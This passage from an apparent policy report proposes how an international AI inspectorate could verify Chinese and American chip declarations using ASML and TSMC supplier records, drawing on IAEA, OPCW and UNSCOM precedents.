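| Iran, 2006–2011 | National intelligence, checked by the IAEA | Voting member | Voted for the main resolutions |
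| Iran, 2020–2026 | National intelligence and IAEA inspections | Voting member | Voted or spoke against resolutions |
| North Korea panel, 2009–2024 | Governments' reports, checked by eight experts | Voting member, sometimes accused | Blocked a report, later abstained on renewal |
| Abandoned chemical weapons | Japanese information and joint digs | Victim | Cooperated, with complaints |

The nationality of the source explains little about how China responds to foreign intelligence. China worked with Japanese experts and Saudi officials, and for several years it voted for resolutions that were based partly on American documents.

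Chinese experts' involvement fits the pattern better. They helped search the Yinhe and dig up the chemical weapons, and they tested the water at Fukushima. But China resisted the North Korea panel and the IAEA board, even though it had an expert on the panel and has a vote on the board. The difference seems to be that Chinese experts handled the physical evidence in the cooperative cases, but mostly dealt with other people's reports on the panel and the board.

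The likely consequences of a finding also mattered. China got a clean-up after accepting the evidence about the chemical weapons, and an American admission after accepting the search of the Yinhe. Accepting the evidence against Iran or North Korea meant supporting pressure on a friendly government. But China supported such pressure on Iran until 2010, while its relations with Washington were better, so consequences cannot fully explain its choices either.

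There are too few cases to separate these explanations. The cases where Chinese experts handled the evidence are also the ones where China expected to gain from the result, and two of them concern Japan's conduct rather than China's. Governments also settle some disputes privately, which would not appear in the table.

None of these disputes involved an accurate accusation against the Chinese government that an inspectorate then confirmed in China, though such a case would matter most for ASML's files. The Yinhe dispute is the closest to the ASML example, but the accusation in it was wrong.

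## Routing supplier data through an international inspectorate

An AI inspectorate that received ASML's files could borrow many of its rules from the IAEA and the OPCW. Both have procedures for using outside information and for hearing the accused state, though neither guarantees that the state can see the original evidence.

### What an accused state can see and answer today

Under the IAEA's statute, each member should provide the information it considers helpful, so governments choose what to send. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and China voted against referring the matter to the UN Security Council.

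Twenty years later, some members were uneasy about the agency's plan to assess each state as a whole, using everything it knew. They asked for clarification in September 2013, and the director general replied with the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Russia in particular objected to conclusions that relied on other governments' intelligence.

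The accused state has a right to answer. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that most IAEA members have accepted, requires the agency to let a state explain an inconsistency before drawing any conclusion from it. The standard safeguards agreement also requires the board to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the board. But neither rule entitles the state to see a document that another government supplied, so Iran had to answer papers it could not examine properly.

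States also worry about leaks from the agency. In a paper for the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties complained of "undesirable incidents of leaks" of confidential information about members' nuclear facilities. ASML and its Chinese customers would have the same complaint if an AI inspectorate leaked their files.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspected state a firmer right to comment. Inspectors have ten days to write a factual report, which the state receives immediately. The state can attach written comments before the report goes to the OPCW's director-general. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may also attach their own observations. An AI inspectorate could copy both rules. But OPCW inspectors report mainly on what they have seen themselves, whereas much of the evidence in the ASML case would be a foreign company's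 records, and China could not comment usefully on records it had not read.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, written by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari after a research event in April 2026, compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

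Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The figures support that reason less than they appear to, because they show what negotiators chose, not whether accused states believed the inspectors. China has dismissed some IAEA reports on Iran as political, even though the IAEA is this kind of inspectorate.

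All ten clauses in the comparison that protect national technical means from interference were in bilateral treaties. The test ban treaty is multilateral but has a similar clause, so the clause may be classified differently in the database.

In the proposal most relevant to supplier data, anomalies in monitoring data, including data on semiconductor exports, would automatically start an inquiry, so no state would have to make an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another can request a challenge inspection at short notice, but no state did so in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who make the proposal, observe that such powers go unused when the suspect has a powerful ally.

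### The UN commission in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments and relied on their intelligence to find what Iraq had hidden. Some of the borrowed American experts worked for US intelligence. US officials later acknowledged that these agents had planted listening devices in Iraq, according to Inter Press Service, and UN sources said the devices had collected information unrelated to disarmament.

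Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and would have done so whether or not it was true, but the American admissions made the charge much harder to dismiss. In early 1999 the Arms Control Association thought that reports of US involvement might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM was not saved by the good deal of accurate work it had done, which included forcing Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

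The Security Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, to review the inspections in Iraq. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* quotes the panel's March 1999 report as recommending monitoring that was "if anything, more intrusive". But the panel also required that the relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only", according to the Acronym Institute, so governments could give information to the inspectors but would get none back. This criticism of the inspectors' practice is more believable because 14 of the panel's 20 members came from the inspecting bodies, UNSCOM and the IAEA.

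In December 1999 the council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors the UN recruited and employed itself. China, France and Russia abstained.

A one-way rule protects the inspected state's secrets, but the inspectors can still receive false information. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The agency checked them against genuine letters from Niger's government, and on 7 March it told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. This finding did not stop the United States from invading Iraq less than two weeks later.

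The weapons inspections in Iraq could lead Beijing to fear that an AI inspectorate would pass off American claims as its own, and also that it would send Chinese secrets to Washington. Checking ASML's records carefully would help only with the first fear.

### What AI proposals leave open

Most proposals for AI agreements expect governments to keep spying on each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using human sources and intercepted communications to find secret projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that intelligence needs no cooperation from the suspect, but is "harder for third parties to verify". It also suggests that a third country could rely on the United States to check China and on China to check the United States, because each would want to catch the other. That motive should make both look hard, but it is also likely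 to make them exaggerate.

A state whose intelligence services find an undeclared site may destroy it before international inspectors can examine it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites Israel's Operation Outside the Box as an example of intelligence identifying an undeclared nuclear site for the IAEA to investigate. But Israel bombed that site, a reactor in Syria, in September 2007, and IAEA inspectors first reached it nine months later, after Syria had cleared the ruins.

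Supplier records are more prominent in proposals that start with chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking new AI chips from the fewer than 20 plants that make them to the data centres that use them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* outlines regular accounting for the most advanced chipmaking machines, perhaps with cameras and guarded gates at the main suppliers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors compare a chip plant's actual capacity with what its government declared.

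These methods are better at catching a customer who hides a machine than a supplier who hides a sale. Scher and Thiergart worry about cheating during production, such as a state planting a backdoor in chips, and suggest that countries examine each other's designs. But they also favour multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment, because fewer countries would then need monitoring. Such controls are a large part of why Beijing distrusts Dutch and Japanese suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists reviewing documents from data centre suppliers among 15 supplementary methods that are too narrow or too easy to evade on their own.

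*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building an International AI Agency out of a network of government AI safety institutes, and letting only countries with certified rules import the most advanced chips. The network included the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Beijing would probably see the agency as a club of the United States and its allies rather than a neutral body, and the import rule as an extension of American export controls.

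*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025) takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable. It describes checks on the chip supply chain as important for many agreements but sets them aside to save space. It does explain one obstacle, which is that joint checks of chip production could reveal the trade secrets partly responsible for TSMC's and Nvidia's lead. Their home governments would see such a leak as a security risk.

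*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts the treaty that comes closest to creating an inspectorate for supplier data. Its technical body would monitor chips from manufacture to installation, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. A council, initially just the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to every sale of chipmaking equipment, so both governments would know about an ASML delivery before the machine left the Netherlands.

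The technical body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments, and each government would run its own verification effort. This is almost the reverse of the panel's rule for Iraq. Scher and colleagues would address the risk of American spying by giving China the same access. That seems fair to the two powers, but both would then have ASML's secrets, and a government with a sensitive source in China would hesitate to tell the inspectorate anything. Scher and colleagues also suggest adopting the intelligence services' rule that nobody passes on information without the originator's permission, which is hard to reconcile with telling both governments everything.

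Having American and Chinese analysts study the data separately doesn't solve the problem of supplier trust either, because both would miss a machine that ASML left out of its records. The draft leaves the methods for monitoring chip production to an unwritten annex, so it doesn't explain how Beijing could test whether a supplier's figures were complete.

The draft would also allow a state with "credible evidence" that another was trying to build superintelligence to take protective action, including military strikes as a last resort, and the council would review the action for compliance. After the strikes on Iran, that would give Beijing more reason to fear that an address in ASML's records could become a target.

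### From service records to a finding about China

The following example shows how a procedure could deal with these problems. It uses the estimate of 343 ASML immersion machines in Chinese plants, but the other figures are invented. Suppose China has declared 337 of them, and ASML's engineers have visited an address missing from China's list.

The inspectorate would start work years before the visit. The agreement would require every toolmaker, including American and Chinese ones, to report monthly on its customers in all countries. ASML would file serial numbers, delivery addresses, and the dates of service visits and shipments of major parts. These records would go straight to the inspectorate instead of through a ministry in The Hague. The main benefit would be that neither ASML nor the Dutch government could send only the files that looked bad for China. But the reports would show how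 fast each Chinese chipmaker was expanding, even if ASML left out prices and production volumes.

ASML could keep its detailed service logs sealed until somebody needed them. Harack and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments for data centres, and the same technique would work here. A mathematical function turns each log, together with a secret random number, into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out the log from the code, and changing a single digit in the log would change the code. The random number prevents outsiders from checking a guess at the log's contents against the code.

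ASML would send the codes to the inspectorate every day. If ASML later opened a log, the inspectorate could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had altered the entry. This would expose fabrication after the event and help to detect copying, since an entry sealed in March can't have been copied from an American briefing in June. The codes would reveal very little secret information. They would not help if the engineer originally wrote something false or never wrote an entry, but numbering the entries consecutively would at least expose deletions.

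Software would then compare ASML's reports with China's declarations and flag the six missing machines. No government would have to accuse China, so the accuser's motive would matter less. But the comparison would also produce false alarms. If 2 per cent of ASML's entries had the wrong address, about seven machines would appear to be in the wrong place even if China had hidden none. The inspectorate should therefore first ask ASML and the customer privately about any mismatch.

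#### Who reads the logs

If the answers did not settle the matter, ASML would open the sealed logs to a team of analysts. The team might include a Chinese, an American and a Dutch expert, with others from countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. They would trace each entry to its author and compare it with freight and customs papers. These checks would be the main protection against copying and would also help detect fabrication. China would also have direct access to the evidence, as at Fukushima.

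Joint analysis puts more trade secrets at risk than any other step, because Chinese and American analysts would both see the machines' service logs. The logs show which parts fail and how often, which Chinese analysts could pass to companies trying to build their own lithography machines. They also show how heavily a Chinese plant uses its machines, which American analysts could pass to the officials who write export controls.

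Analysts could work in a closed room, without phones, and leave with no copies. Harack and colleagues consider a stricter version for the most sensitive AI data, in which human assessors would live apart from most of society for a time after seeing it. That seems excessive for service logs. It would be easier to hide engineers' names and any technical detail irrelevant to a machine's location, provided the whole team agreed on what to hide.

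#### China's reply

China would then have a fixed time to answer, with access to everything its own analyst had seen. Scher and colleagues would require an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a clarification. If Carla Freeman is right that Chinese officials wait for their top leaders to decide on a response, even ten days may be tight. A single extension of 20 days would be sensible, since a chip plant is hard to move. If China missed the final deadline, the inspectorate would record the lack of an answer and go on to the next step, without treating silence as an admission.

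China might have a simple reply, such as showing that a reseller had stored the machines in a warehouse or that a company had forgotten to declare them. Letting the accused state respond corrects honest mistakes as well as fabrication, because that state often has records that nobody else does. It also gives a guilty government time to prepare, so satellites should monitor the building in the meantime.

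Letting China rebut the evidence could expose a source if the evidence included a tip from an ASML engineer or a Chinese employee. The inspectorate could open an inquiry based on a secret tip but base its finding only on evidence that China had seen. Some true accusations would then fail for lack of evidence. Routine reports would not expose a source, because China already knows that ASML files them.

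#### The visit and the finding

Inspectors would then go to the address to check whether any of the six machines were there. They would need to read serial numbers, but not see what the plant was making. China could cover other equipment, just as the test ban treaty allows states to cover equipment unrelated to testing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the inspected and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors. After Natanz, China would probably object to ASML employees as inspectors, although they know the machines best.

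A visit is the strongest check because it depends least on who supplied the records. In the earlier example, Brazil put the chance of a secret plant at 47 per cent after one report. Suppose inspectors would find the machines 95 per cent of the time if the plant were at that address, and mistakenly report them 1 per cent of the time if it were not. Finding the machines would raise Brazil's estimate to 99 per cent, and finding nothing would lower it to about 4 per cent. The burden falls mostly on China, because even a narrow visit reveals the plant's size and security.

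Finally, the analysts would publish a short finding with their names or nationalities and any dissent. Dissenters would have to identify the fact or inference they dispute. Readers could see whether only the Americans and Dutch accepted the evidence, which would help them judge the analysts' motives. The Chinese analyst might face serious trouble at home for signing a finding against China, so a Chinese dissent would be weak evidence that the finding was wrong. Other governments would learn more from whether the Brazilian and Indonesian analysts signed. Even a short finding would disclose something about ASML's customers, so the inspectorate should let ASML and China propose deletions before publication.

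### From Taiwanese records to a finding about the United States

China would use the same procedure to check American declarations. Suppose that the United States declares that its companies received 1 million AI chips of a certain type in a year. TSMC's reports show that it processed 30,000 wafers for American customers, with space for 60 such chips on each. If 70 per cent of the chips work, TSMC made 1.26 million. (These figures are invented too.)

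The gap depends heavily on the share of chips that work, which chipmakers call the yield. The gap would be only 80,000 chips at a 60 per cent yield and 440,000 at 80 per cent. TSMC guards its yields closely because they reveal its costs and how far ahead of its competitors it is. Counting finished chips by serial number would be more accurate and reveal less.

Memory deliveries offer a second check on TSMC's figure. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a market that two or three companies dominate. If each of these chips needs eight stacks, and the memory makers delivered 10 million for them, TSMC could have finished up to 1.25 million chips. The memory makers keep their own accounts, so this estimate is separate from TSMC's figure. But the leading ones are South Korean and American, and China might suspect that they share TSMC's reasons for protecting American customers. Their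 figure would be most persuasive if it supported the accusation, because they would then be reporting against their own interests.

The United States would have the same deadline to reply. It might show that 170,000 of the missing 250,000 chips went to American-owned data centres abroad, whose host countries had declared them, and that 30,000 were in a warehouse. That would leave 50,000 unexplained.

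Inspectors could not find those 50,000 by visiting declared data centres, but they could check whether the declared chips were there. Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample. If 5 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. To find the undeclared chips, inspectors would have to trace their serial numbers through server makers and shipping companies.

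The steps would have different costs here, because the secrets would belong mainly to TSMC, its customers and the US government.

| Step | Main fault it repairs | Main cost in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on all of TSMC's customers | Selection | Nvidia's competitors could learn its order volumes from a leak |
| Daily codes for sealed production records | Later fabrication | Very little |
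| Comparison with memory makers' deliveries | Copying | The memory makers also expose their customers |
| Mixed team reading TSMC's records | Fabrication and copying | Chinese analysts might learn TSMC's yields |
| American reply | Honest mistakes and fabrication | Washington might have to reveal military uses |
| Visits to data centres | All four faults | Inspectors learn about the sites' security |
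| Finding with published dissent | Motive | Analysts may face pressure at home |

The most awkward American reply would be that the remaining chips were in a secret military or intelligence data centre. The United States might refuse to let anyone visit, just as China might refuse access to a plant that made chips for its armed forces. For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. An inspector from a country that both sides accepted might count the chips without learning what they did. If the United States refused even that, the inspectorate should report that 50,000 chips remained unexplained, without claiming that the United States had broken the agreement.

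Regular reporting matters more here than in the Chinese case, because Taiwan's government has a strong reason to protect the United States. If TSMC had to report every month, its managers would not have to decide whether to accuse anyone.

### Objections

A government could gain control over the inspectorate's staff. Americans spied on Iraq from inside UNSCOM, and Chinese law requires citizens to assist their country's intelligence services. The inspectorate would also struggle to match industry pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers developing frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate might therefore borrow experts from companies or governments, as UNSCOM did.

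Supplier data would be less exposed to this than other parts of an AI agreement, because comparing serial numbers requires auditors and customs specialists more than AI engineers. Mixed teams also help, since falsifying a finding would require analysts from rival countries to cooperate, but they would not prevent an analyst from passing secrets home. Limiting who can open each record, and logging who does, would make leaks easier to trace, though skilled spies might evade these controls.

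China or the United States could also delay a case until it no longer mattered. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. China insisted on a higher threshold in the test ban talks, which suggests that it would resist such a rule, and Washington might too.

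The agreement could limit the veto to the visit. The earlier steps of comparing records, opening logs and asking for a reply would follow a timetable that no government could stop. If China or the United States then vetoed the visit, the inspectorate would still give every member the evidence and a note of the refusal, though this would be a weaker outcome than an inspection.

American legal power over the companies is harder to deal with. The US government could order a company to withhold a report, or threaten to cut off parts that ASML needs. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, so ASML or TSMC might need an American licence to let a Chinese analyst read certain logs.

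The United States would have to exempt the inspectorate's work in its own law before the agreement took effect. The 1998 act that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies is a precedent. China would need a matching exemption to rule out lawsuits like Wingtech's. If Washington later ordered ASML to stop reporting, the missing reports would show that something was wrong. A quiet request to leave out one machine would be harder to notice. Inspectors might catch the omission by comparing ASML's reports with its suppliers' deliveries. Chinese customers could also contradict a false report about themselves, but China would have no such customers to ask about chips in the United States.

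The last difficulty is Taiwan's standing. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement for AI would make the United States a party to producing evidence about its own chips. Beijing could reasonably object to that even if it accepted the IAEA's wording about Taiwan.

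A contract between the inspectorate and TSMC would be less awkward, because no government would have to sign the reports. TSMC also has a plant in Nanjing, which gives Beijing some legal power over the company, though not over its records in Taiwan. Taiwan's government would still have to permit visits to the company's main plants, and it would be very unlikely to admit officials from Beijing. China could instead nominate experts from a third country, such as Pakistan or Switzerland, to read the original production records in Taiwan. China accepted Saudi help in searching the Yinhe, though Chinese officials were also present.
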